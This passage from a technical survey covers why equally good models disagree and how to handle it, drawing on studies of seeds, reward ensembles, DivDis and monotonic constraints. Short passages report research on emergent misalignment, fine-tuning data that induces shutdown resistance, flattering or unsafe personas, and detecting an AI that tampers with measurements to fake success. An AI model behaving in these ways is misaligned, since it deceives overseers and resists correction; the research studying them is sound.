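Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tracked disagreement between language models during training. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. At each checkpoint, the researchers compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and averaged the results over 4,662 positions in ordinary text.

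| Training steps | What the models predict | Similarity between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probability for every token | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | Overall token frequencies, with little regard to context | Rises sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Predictions that begin to use context | Falls sharply |
| From 2,000 | Predictions that use context increasingly well | Rises slowly, and faster in larger models |

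After models trained from different random seeds had diverged, the larger ones became more alike again. The smallest never really did, and ended training about as far apart as they began. Models of all sizes kept improving throughout training, even while they were diverging. This is possible because two models can approach the correct probabilities in different ways.

In the early phases of training, the models agree even though they have learned little. At the start, they agree because their initial weights make every token about equally likely. By step 256, they agree because they have all learned which tokens are common, but they still make almost no use of the preceding text.

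Later in training, predictions from different seeds agreed more on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the predictions ended further apart than they had started. We would expect this if the amount of relevant data limited agreement, since training includes many more examples of common words. The researchers found broadly similar patterns on a grammar test and in a family of BERT models, although the BERT checkpoints began too late to show the first two phases.

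### Better constrained, or the same arbitrary choice

Larger models might agree more because they learn patterns that rule out other answers, or because their size averages away the random differences between training runs and leaves only the bias they share. The results of Fehlauer and colleagues favour the first explanation for ordinary text, since models that had all learned the true probabilities would have to agree. But the models were small by current standards, and the test text came from the same source as the training text, so the experiment is weak evidence about questions that the training text leaves open.

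The training loss helps to separate the two explanations. A wide network can normally reproduce any function that a narrower network of the same type can compute, for example by giving the extra units an output weight of zero. Widening a network therefore can't eliminate an alternative that already fits the data perfectly. It can rule out an alternative only by reaching a lower loss than that alternative does. This can happen with language models, because larger ones usually predict text better. In the random-feature model, every network fits the data exactly, so the increasing agreement comes entirely from the shared bias. Kirsch's digit networks look closer to the random-feature model, since their accuracy stayed about the same while their disagreement fell.

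Accuracy on new cases is less helpful for telling whether models agree because the training data determine the answer or because the models share a bias. If (2, 1) houses really sell for 3, the models that start from (0, 0) are right, even though the original sales did not determine the price. Still, if a bias has given good answers on similar inputs, that is a practical reason to trust its next answer. Errors common to every run, like those all 100 BERT models made on some kinds of sentence, don't settle the question either, because they could be structural failures.

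A modeller can search directly for a model that disagrees by looking for a different rule that also does well on held-out data, such as classifying the stacked images by vehicle instead of by digit. Adding the new input to the training data with a different label, then checking whether the network can still fit everything, is less informative. An overparameterised network can often memorise one extra label, so almost every prediction would look underdetermined. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, propose a general method that trains each new network on features the earlier ones did not use. Their ensembles were significantly more robust to random noise. If such a search finds alternatives among small models but repeatedly fails among large ones, that would support the view that the large ones are better constrained.

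Changing the architecture or optimiser is an easier check, but agreement afterwards is still weak evidence. Shah and colleagues found the same preference for the simplest feature in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

The CoinRun experiments suggest a stronger test, which is to add a few training examples that distinguish between the possible rules. If the models then change their answers to the disputed questions but still do as well on the original data, the original data did not determine those answers. Adding the earlier (3,1) sale has this effect on the wide random-feature models, changing their price for the (2,1) house but not for the (1,1) house.

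## Testing pretrained language models and reward models

Engineers usually pretrain a language model to predict text from a very large collection before they fine-tune it. Each stage involves its own random choices, and varying only the fine-tuning seed leaves the pretraining choices fixed.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can hide an underdetermined prediction, as the house model shows. Suppose two pretraining runs on the original sales end at the weights (1.5, 0.5) and (1, 1). Prices then rise, and we fine-tune both models on a newer sale, a (1,1) house for 2.2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, so the models end at (1.6, 0.6) and (1.1, 1.1) and price the (2,1) house at 3.8 and 3.3. Repeating the fine-tuning from (1.5, 0.5) gives 3.8 every time, because the new sale, like the original ones, doesn't constrain the difference between the weights, and fine-tuning leaves that difference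 unchanged.

A complete test would therefore repeat both stages. But repeating pretraining even a few times costs too much for the largest language models, so most evidence about pretraining seeds comes from much smaller ones.

### 278 pretraining runs

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained a language model 278 times, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. To make this many runs practical, they used a small six-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and an artificial language about 5,175 real cities. Each training text states a geometric fact, such as the distance between two cities. The cities appear only as code numbers, without coordinates, so the network has to learn from these facts how the cities relate to one another.

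The researchers then fine-tuned every network on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, either all four cities were in the Americas or none were. The test questions mixed the two groups, and an answer within 10 degrees counted as correct.

The final pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but each network's highest accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Guessing gives 6%, and always answering with the most common angle gives 10%. Yang and Park count only scores above 20.5% as real generalisation, because networks that had never seen the two groups together in pretraining scored up to 20%.

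| Accuracy on mixed questions | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| 40% or more | 3 |
| 30% to 40% | 12 |
| 20.5% to 30% | 47 |
| 20.5% or less | 216 |

A 5% difference in loss could matter, so Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the networks from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss. Accuracy still ranged from 8% to 45%. Choosing the run with the lowest final loss would not have helped much. The 10% of runs with the lowest loss included two of the 15 best networks, and one or two would be expected by chance.

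Ordinary accuracy after fine-tuning was somewhat more informative. The median network scored 89% on new questions about a single group, and networks' scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.51 with their accuracy on mixed questions. But many networks that did well on the single-group questions failed on the mixed ones.

To compare the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, the researchers picked 43 pretrained networks at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining run accounted for about 74% of the variance in accuracy on mixed questions. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for networks near the 20.5% threshold. One of these scored from 9% to 31% across its ten seeds.

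Neither good starting weights nor a good data order was enough by itself to produce a good score. Yang and Park took the starting weights and data orders from ten runs and pretrained a new network for each of the 90 other combinations. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in a new combination.

A researcher who did only a few pretraining runs could easily miss the variation. Since 78% of these networks failed to generalise, there would be a 28% chance that all of five runs failed, and still an 8% chance with ten.

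### Copying what a network has learned

The network turns each city code into a list of 128 numbers, which every layer updates. Yang and Park treat the list after the fifth layer as the network's representation of the city. They suspected that differences in these representations explained why the same fine-tuning worked for some networks but not others.

A separate version of the experiment added each city's true coordinates to the network's internal numbers during both stages. Accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When each city was given a different city's coordinates, accuracy stayed at 17%, so the gain came from the correct geometry and not just from a consistent marker for each city.

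They next tried to copy the representation of one of the best networks, the teacher, into poor ones. They trained each poor network on ordinary pretraining text to minimise

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the output of the fifth layer on text x and θ stands for the weights. They kept this penalty in place during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same poor networks to copy the teacher's predictions of the next symbol instead. The table gives the accuracy on mixed questions. Networks A and B had ordinary pretraining, while network C's pretraining data never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

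| Treatment | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 7.3% | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 28.0% | 27.1% | 32.0% |

Copying the predictions did make them more similar. For network B, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher fell from 0.095 to 0.021. Two pretrained models can therefore make very similar predictions on ordinary text and still respond differently to the same fine-tuning. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger language models grow more alike across seeds late in training, but this does not by itself show that the models would respond alike to fine-tuning.

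When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, network A's accuracy reached 20% and then fell back to 13%, while network B's reached only 10%. Fine-tuning without the penalty apparently altered the copied representation before the networks could make full use of it. Even with the penalty, accuracy was far below the 90% that the true coordinates made possible.

Network C is the closest parallel to the house model. Its training data let it learn a map of each group of cities but only weakly constrained how the two maps fit together. One (3,1) sale was enough to settle every house price. But training Network C on facts that related the two groups did not help when those facts were added after the original pretraining, and none of 25 runs exceeded the 20.5% threshold. Later data may contain the missing information but fail to undo what the network learned earlier.

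Yang and Park also found a way to predict which networks would generalise without testing them on mixed questions. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on rapid changes to its representation. Many networks that generalised poorly could then no longer learn even the ordinary questions, so accuracy on those questions predicted which networks generalised, with an AUC of 0.95. It isn't known whether this check works for larger models.

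### The same experiment in Pythia

Pythia is a family of language models whose developers released versions pretrained from ten different seeds. Yang and Park fine-tuned the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters on facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. They tested the models on which country a person lives in, using people whose two facts the models had seen only separately.

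With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones. Each model was fine-tuned with only one seed, so part of each range may come from randomness in fine-tuning.

Copying a representation from another seed raised the accuracy of the worst smaller model from 22% to 40%. Holding that model close to its own original representation raised it only to 26%. Models trained to copy the teacher's predictions agreed with it on the next token 92% to 96% of the time, but their accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning. Copying from layers 20 and 22 of 24 raised the accuracy of two weak models of the larger size from 28% and 37% to around 50%.

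These results support the main finding, but the researchers had to search for settings that worked. In an early attempt with the larger models, they copied from shallower layers with a heavier penalty, which worked no better than the control. One of the two teachers they finally used scored only 30% after ordinary fine-tuning, but they chose it because it did well when they restricted changes to its representation.

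Yang and Park don't know which property of a representation makes fine-tuning succeed. Simple measurements of the map's geometry barely predicted the results in the city experiment. It is unknown whether large commercial models vary as much between pretraining seeds.

### Checkpoints from one pretraining run

Researchers can also make comparisons with less compute by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open language model with versions of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by an unsolved sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The model can either do the arithmetic or continue the sequence.

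The larger model answered 81% of these questions correctly after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and about 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout pretraining.

Fine-tuning results also depended on the checkpoint. Earlier research had found that training a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wen and colleagues applied the same insecure-code training to a series of checkpoints. Some became more likely to choose harmful answers, and others became slightly less likely.

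The researchers also compared a checkpoint that had done consistently well on their tests with one that had done consistently badly. After identical training on mathematics, the better one scored 36.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the other scored 29.8%. After general training, the better one scored 53% and the other 21% on resisting attacks in which someone else writes the start of the model's answer. The researchers picked these checkpoints for their contrasting results, so the gaps are probably larger than they would be between two checkpoints chosen at random.

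The later checkpoint has seen more text, so this is not strictly underdetermination by the same training data. But the extra 20 billion tokens are less than 1% of the 2.17 trillion already used, and random shuffling determined which documents they came from. A single extra training step hardly changed the model's answers, so the swings are not just noise between steps. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple ways of solving a problem compete with general ones for limited capacity, and that recent data determines which prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they made the model's behaviour more stable by choosing the documents for further training, which fits this explanation.

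Checkpoints from one pretraining run can't replace separate runs, because they share everything that happened earlier in that run. In the city experiment, the networks' ranking at the matched loss correlated at about 0.8 with their final ranking, so comparing late checkpoints of one run would have missed most of the variation between seeds.

### Stable patterns across model families

Other results suggest that fine-tuning has more predictable effects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied personas, which are consistent patterns of behaviour such as giving unsafe advice or flattering the user. They fine-tuned five models from four families to show a persona in one subject, then measured how often it appeared in other subjects. They varied the learning rate, training length, amount of data and other settings.

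For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line of the form

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β·Φ⁻¹(p_trained),

where p_trained and p_new are the rates of the behaviour in the trained subject and the new one. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions should then do so for about 31% of questions on home repairs. If the medical rate rises to 84%, the home-repair rate should rise to about 54%.

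The line explained at least 90% of the variation in 14 pairs of subjects, even with all five models pooled. Predicting the results of a model left out of the calculation was harder, with a median of 94% of the variation explained for flattery but only 67% for unsafe advice. There were also exceptions, such as when the training subject was extreme sports and the new subject was medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for OLMo and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

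These lines are partly compatible with the differences between checkpoints. A checkpoint that learns less from the insecure code could also behave less harmfully elsewhere, which would move it along a line rather than off it. But a rising line doesn't easily explain why the same training made some checkpoints safer than before. Mukherjee and colleagues also used only one released version of each model, so their experiment provides little evidence about other seeds or checkpoints of that model.

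A stable rate also leaves individual answers open, because two models with the same rate can be unsafe on different questions.

The line depends on which weights training is allowed to change. The slope for home repairs was 0.37 when the researchers trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, and 0.63 when they trained only the first three. Models that had learned the medical behaviour equally well could therefore differ in how far it spread. Anyone making a claim about whether fine-tuning data determine behaviour in other subjects should specify which layers were trained.

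Some effects of fine-tuning are consistent across models even though people don't expect them, so a surprising result is not necessarily an accident of one training run. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but cause unrelated behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. They searched with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but many of the effects also appeared in models of other sizes and families. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets predicted the effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

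### Reward models that agree until someone uses them

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would like them. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. They can then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, or use best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

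The usual training method leaves one part of the score completely undetermined. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Adding the same amount to every answer to a question therefore changes neither the training loss nor the ranking. But it can ruin the median or minimum score of several reward models, because each may have added a different amount. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this with a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

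Their main experiment was about differences that do affect the ranking. They pretrained the language model T5 from five seeds at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. One task was to judge summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and another was to judge replies from a digital assistant. On both tasks, the 25 largest models were nearly equally accurate on held-out data, averaging 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on replies (standard deviation 0.6 points).

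The models often disagreed about which of many summaries was best. The table shows how often two of the largest models chose the same summary.

| Summaries to choose from | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 50% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 6% |
| 64 | 43% | 26% | 2% |

The top summaries among the 64 may be almost equally good, so some of this decline is harmless and the scores are more informative. A randomly generated summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 according to the model that chose it, 2.63 according to models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 according to models from other runs. Models from other runs therefore measured about a quarter less improvement over a random summary than the model that chose it.

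Selecting answers by their reward model score favours answers that the model overrates, so part of the apparent improvement is false. Other reward models from the same pretraining run share some of these errors, so their scores also show part of the false improvement. Reinforcement learning also reduced agreement between reward models, especially when the language model was allowed to move far from its starting point.

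Eisenstein and colleagues next averaged the scores of five reward models. They measured the share of questions on which a larger reward model gave the selected answer a higher score than an ordinary one.

| Task | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

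The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the smaller models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. A separate language model that was not trained on those preferences also rated summaries higher when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. For assistant replies, its ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble, though both beat a single model. The pretraining runs also used different samples of text, so the extra benefit may not come from random starting weights alone.

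Averaging did not remove errors common to all five reward models. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to make an assistant more helpful, about half of its replies became lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The reward models all favoured these changes, so disagreement between them did not reveal the errors.

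### When averaging reward models helps

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain both the gains from averaging and the errors that remain. They consider a language model trained to obtain a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. The best solution gives answer y a probability proportional to

π(y)·e^(r(y)/λ),

where π(y) is its original probability, r(y) is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for changing.

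Overrating an answer by 1 therefore multiplies its probability, relative to correctly rated answers, by e^(1/λ). This factor is about 2.7 when λ is 1 and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. When the penalty is weak, an error too small to affect held-out accuracy can largely determine which answers the language model gives.

Suppose we average the rewards of n independently trained models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the result approaches what we would get from the average of every reward model the training procedure could produce, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A large enough ensemble therefore gives nearly the ideal result if the procedure's average is correct, but adding models won't correct an error they all share, such as a tendency to overrate lists.

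The stage at which randomness enters training matters for the same reason. Suppose the error in a score has three parts: an error of 1 shared by every model, a random error with variance 3 from the pretraining seed, and a random error with variance 1 from the fine-tuning seed.

| Reward models averaged | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| One | 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 |
| Five from the same pretraining run | 1 + 3 + 1/5 = 4.2 |
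| Five from different pretraining runs | 1 + (3 + 1)/5 = 1.8 |
| Unlimited, from different pretraining runs | 1 |

The theorem also applies to fine-tuning ensembles, but errors from their single pretraining run then count as shared. It assumes that rewards are bounded and that the language model has reached the best possible trade-off between reward and change. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n selection came close to that optimum, while three standard training methods fell well short. The guarantee is also weak when λ is small, because the worst-case gap between the ensemble and its limit grows exponentially with 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles, so the evidence that ensembles help in practice comes from earlier work, including that of Eisenstein and colleagues.

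### Why asking one model many times is a different test

Language models usually choose each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Repeated answers from one model are not an ensemble, because they all come from the same weights. If one model always outputs "yes" and an equally good model always outputs "no", sampling either one repeatedly would not reveal the disagreement. Samples can also vary when all the models make the same predictions. For example, every model might output "heads" half the time when prompted for the result of a coin toss.

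Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether repeated sampling reveals that a programming task is vague. They use "underspecified" to describe a task description with several reasonable readings, not a training pipeline. In one example, the task was to find the largest value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

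The researchers used versions of 378 short programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled ten programs per task from each of three models and ran them on the same test inputs. All ten programs behaved identically for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and how the tasks had been altered. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24% to 62%.

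In 23% to 55% of the vague tasks, all ten programs behaved identically and failed the original tests. Some of these failures were unavoidable because requirements needed to pass the tests had been deleted from the task. But because the programs didn't vary, the user had no sign that anything was missing.

Drawing more samples from a model gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour, but the result applies only to that model. If ten independent samples all behave the same way, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of the model writing a program that behaves differently is below about 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

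The amount of variation also depends on the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common without changing the weights. With GPT-4.1-mini on the original versions of the tasks, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the share of consistently wrong results from 15.1% to 10.3%. The training data and the set of equally good models stayed the same. To test for underdetermination, we would have to give the same prompts to models from different training runs and compare the probabilities they assign to each answer.

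## What to do about an underdetermined prediction

When equally good models disagree about an input, a well-chosen new label can rule some of them out. Without one, the modeller can use knowledge of the subject to narrow the set of models, combine their answers, pass the case to a person, or report that the answer is undetermined.

### Labels that separate the models

If a (2,1) house sold for 3.5, that sale would determine the predicted price of every house, because only the weights (1.5, 0.5) fit both it and the original sales. Selling a (10,10) house wouldn't narrow down the weights, because all the exact fits to the original sales predict the same price for it.

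We can label the input on which the candidate models differ most. The fits (1, 1) and (0, 2) differ by 0 at (10,10), by 1 at (2,1) and by 9 at (10,1). A larger gap reduces the effect of noise in the label. If the sale price at (2,1) is off by $20,000, w1 is off by 0.2 and the predicted price at (10,1) is off by $180,000. The same error in a sale at (10,1) would change the predicted price at (2,1) by only about $2,200. But a house with ten bedrooms and one bathroom is unusual, and the linear formula may not hold there. It is safer to choose among inputs on which the model will be used.

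More data of the same kind may not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It proves that if a misleading cue behaves the same way in all of them, even unlimited data can leave the right features unidentifiable. The theory predicts that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

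### Training models to disagree

Using disagreement between models to choose which input to label requires models that disagree, and retraining with new random seeds often doesn't produce them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train models to disagree. Their method, DivDis, uses labelled training data and unlabelled inputs from the setting where the model will be used. In their example, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier can fit these photographs using either the animal or the background, and labelling one photograph of a cow in a desert shows which is right.

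DivDis trains a network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. Training minimises

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁·Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂·Σ R(fᵢ),

where L is a head's loss on the labelled data and I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data. R is a penalty that stops a head from giving almost every unlabelled input the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms.

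Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. If both labels are equally common, two identical heads have one bit of mutual information. So do a head and its exact opposite, which disagree about everything but use the same feature. Lee and colleagues therefore minimise mutual information rather than simply maximising disagreement. An animal classifier and a background classifier have zero mutual information if the four combinations of animal and background are equally common.

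DivDis then ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and the modeller keeps the head that gets the most right.

Lee and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, after removing every training image of a waterbird over land or a landbird over water. On the combination of bird and background where each method did worst, DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%, while an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Adding the same label-based selection step to the ensemble raised its score only to 36.0%, presumably because neither network had learned to rely on the bird.

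DivDis with four labels also beat two retraining methods that used 128. But DivDis also learned from unlabelled photographs of birds over the "wrong" background, so comparing label counts understates the data it needs. In many applications, collecting such photographs may be harder than labelling four of them.

On images that stack a digit above a vehicle, DivDis exceeded 75% accuracy on new combinations, where ordinary training did no better than guessing. One label was enough to pick the better head. A person could also choose without a new label by looking at a map of the image regions each head relied on, since one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

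The method also worked on tumour images from a hospital that was not in the labelled data, scoring 90.4%, against 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. It was less successful on CelebA, the collection of celebrity faces. Its worst-group accuracy on the standard version of that task was 55.0%. A rival method called JTT reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it on worst-group accuracy, but 40.6% when they tuned it on average accuracy.

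### When the heads learn the wrong alternatives

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and a similar method, D-BAT, which rewards complete disagreement. Changing the unlabelled data lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. Using the second-best architecture or pretraining method instead of the best lowered it by up to 20 points. Training more than two candidates did not meaningfully improve results. Labels cannot select the right rule if none of the candidates has learned it.

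Each method assumes something about how often the rules conflict in the unlabelled data. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled photographs show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. The animal and background classifiers then agree on the other 90%. If the two labels are equally common, the classifiers' predictions have about 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis penalises mutual information, so it penalises this pair of classifiers, even though it should find them.

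*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method that encourages heads to disagree on only a chosen share of the unlabelled inputs, starting with those where they already disagree most. On the standard Waterbirds task, where a few training photographs break the pattern, ACE scored 70.9% on the worst combination with a share of 50% and 53.9% with a share of 10%. DivDis scored 67.7%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points between runs, so the better ACE result is not clearly ahead. Daniels and colleagues can estimate a suitable share from the validation loss, but they call their cut-off somewhat ad hoc. They also warn that heads may satisfy the method by disagreeing over unrelated features.

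ACE was also applied to a problem from AI safety. A classifier must learn whether an outcome was good, but in its trusted training data good outcomes and good measurements always occur together. A classifier that judges only the measurements would fit that data equally well, but it would be wrong when an AI system tampers with the measurements to fake a good outcome. ACE was better than DivDis at telling real successes from faked ones, though a method that looks for evidence of tampering did best.

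Training candidates to disagree takes less computation when they share more of their network. Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, because the network processes a batch of unlabelled inputs as well as a labelled batch. The heads share most of the network, which limits the extra computation each one needs. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) describes training an ensemble to disagree on supplied inputs as computationally demanding.

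### Constraints from knowledge of the subject

If nobody can supply a new label, knowledge of the subject may rule out some of the fits. Suppose we know that an extra bedroom or bathroom never lowers the price of a house. Then neither weight can be negative, so w1 must be between 0 and 2, and the price at (2, 1) between $200,000 and $400,000. This monotonicity constraint excludes the fit (7, −5) but allows both (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5).

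A stronger constraint narrows the range further, but it may be wrong. If an agent insists that a bathroom adds at least as much value as a bedroom, w1 can't exceed 1 and the price can't exceed $300,000. If such houses sell for $350,000, the constraint has excluded the right answer. The original two sales would not reveal the mistake, because models that obey the constraint still fit them exactly.

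Invariances work in a similar way. Requiring a classifier to give the same answer when the background changes would exclude the grass-and-sand rule, even if the training data contained no photograph of a cow in the desert. The same requirement would discard useful information in a task where the background helps.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used data on 85,432 prostate cancer patients to try monotonic constraints on a model that predicts whether a patient will be alive ten years after treatment. A model based on decision trees sometimes predicted higher survival as the tumour stage or another measure of severity got worse, with everything else held fixed. After surveying five clinicians and discussing the answers with a clinical colleague, the researchers chose nine features, including age and tumour stage,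 for which a higher value should never improve predicted survival.

Adding these constraints removed the irregularities and left the AUC at 0.77. To test the effect of sample size, Vallon and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance with 100 or 200 patients but made no visible difference with larger samples. The two models' predictions grew more alike with more data but never fully converged.

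Reversing the nine constraints, so that worse disease could never lower predicted survival, made performance significantly worse at every sample size. The data were therefore enough to reject badly wrong constraints. But equal AUCs can't show that the sensible constraints made individual predictions more accurate, so the case for the constrained model rests on the clinicians' knowledge.

Clinicians did not reliably prefer the constrained model's explanations. Six clinicians compared explanations from the two models for a total of 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. They preferred the constrained model's explanation 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is consistent with chance. The odds of choosing it rose by about 34% for each unit of difference between the explanations. Only one clinician saw each patient's explanations, so the experiment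 can't show whether clinicians would have agreed.

Reasons attached to individual examples can also act as constraints. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that models trained with such reasons consistently gave the same predictions on test data, while models trained only on labels needed large datasets to reach similar agreement. Models given the same mistaken reason would presumably agree too, so agreement doesn't show that the predictions are correct.

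### Averaging and reconciling the answers

Averaging can improve accuracy when models make different mistakes. In the earlier loan example, models A, B and C each misjudge one of the five borrowers, but a majority vote gets all five right. However, the result of the vote doesn't show that three of the decisions depended on the choice of model. For the (2,1) house, averaging over many random starts gives a stable price of $300,000, although the sales data fit any other price equally well.

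Averaging can also help a model adjust to unfamiliar, unlabelled images. A common approach, called test-time adaptation, changes some of the network's weights to make its predictions on the new images more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran one such method from five seeds on images with zoom blur. All five runs reached almost the same objective value, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

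The researchers instead adapted several copies of these weights, rewarded the copies for making different predictions, and averaged those predictions. On the blurred images, this method gave 54.8%, compared with 47.2% for averaging independently adapted copies and 38.4% on average for a single adapted network.

Averaging adapted copies of a network can't recover an answer that nearly every copy has lost. In another test, on foggy images with a changing mix of object types, a different network scored 33.6% before adaptation and 1.0% after it. Plain averaging of adapted copies gave 1.4%, and two of the versions that push copies apart gave 1.9% and 4.3%.

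Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, change the conflicting models themselves. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, finds the two models that differ most on a validation set and selects the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It uses the labels to identify the model that does worse on those cases, then shifts that model's predictions by

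z = λ·(ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ)·(c̄ − f̄),

where ȳ is the average label, f̄ is the model's average prediction, and c̄ is the original average prediction of all the models.

Suppose model A gives each of 100 applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and model B gives each a 50% chance. The average over all the models is 65%, and 60 of the applicants repaid. Model A has the larger squared error, so the method corrects its prediction towards both the observed rate of 60% and the average of 65%. With λ = 0.5, the two differences have equal weight, and the correction is 0.5·(−0.20) + 0.5·(−0.15) = −0.175. Model A's prediction becomes 62.5%, and the gap between the models falls from 30 points to 12.5. The method keeps a correction only if it reduces the error by a set amount, then applies it to new cases on which the two models differ in the same direction.

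Haghighat and colleagues tested this on 25 models for each of four datasets. In the table, disagreement is the share of comparisons in which two models' probabilities differ by more than 5 points. All changes are relative to averaging the original models, which does not change how much they disagree.

| Prediction | Disagreement after reconciliation | Accuracy after reconciliation | Accuracy with a random model for each person |
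|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | −99.7% | +0.3% | −1.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | −99.8% | −0.7% | −3.3% |
| Mobility | −90.5% | +1.0% | −1.2% |
| Travel time | −96.1% | +2.6% | −4.2% |

Reconciliation nearly eliminated disagreement between models, with little or no loss of accuracy. But part of each correction moves a model towards the group average, so some of the new agreement is built into the method. On the travel data, using the best single model improved accuracy as much as reconciliation did.

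The labels in the validation set also limit what reconciliation can settle. If every validation house has equal numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, all the exact fits predict the same price for each of those houses, so the method has nothing to correct and the price at (2,1) remains undetermined.

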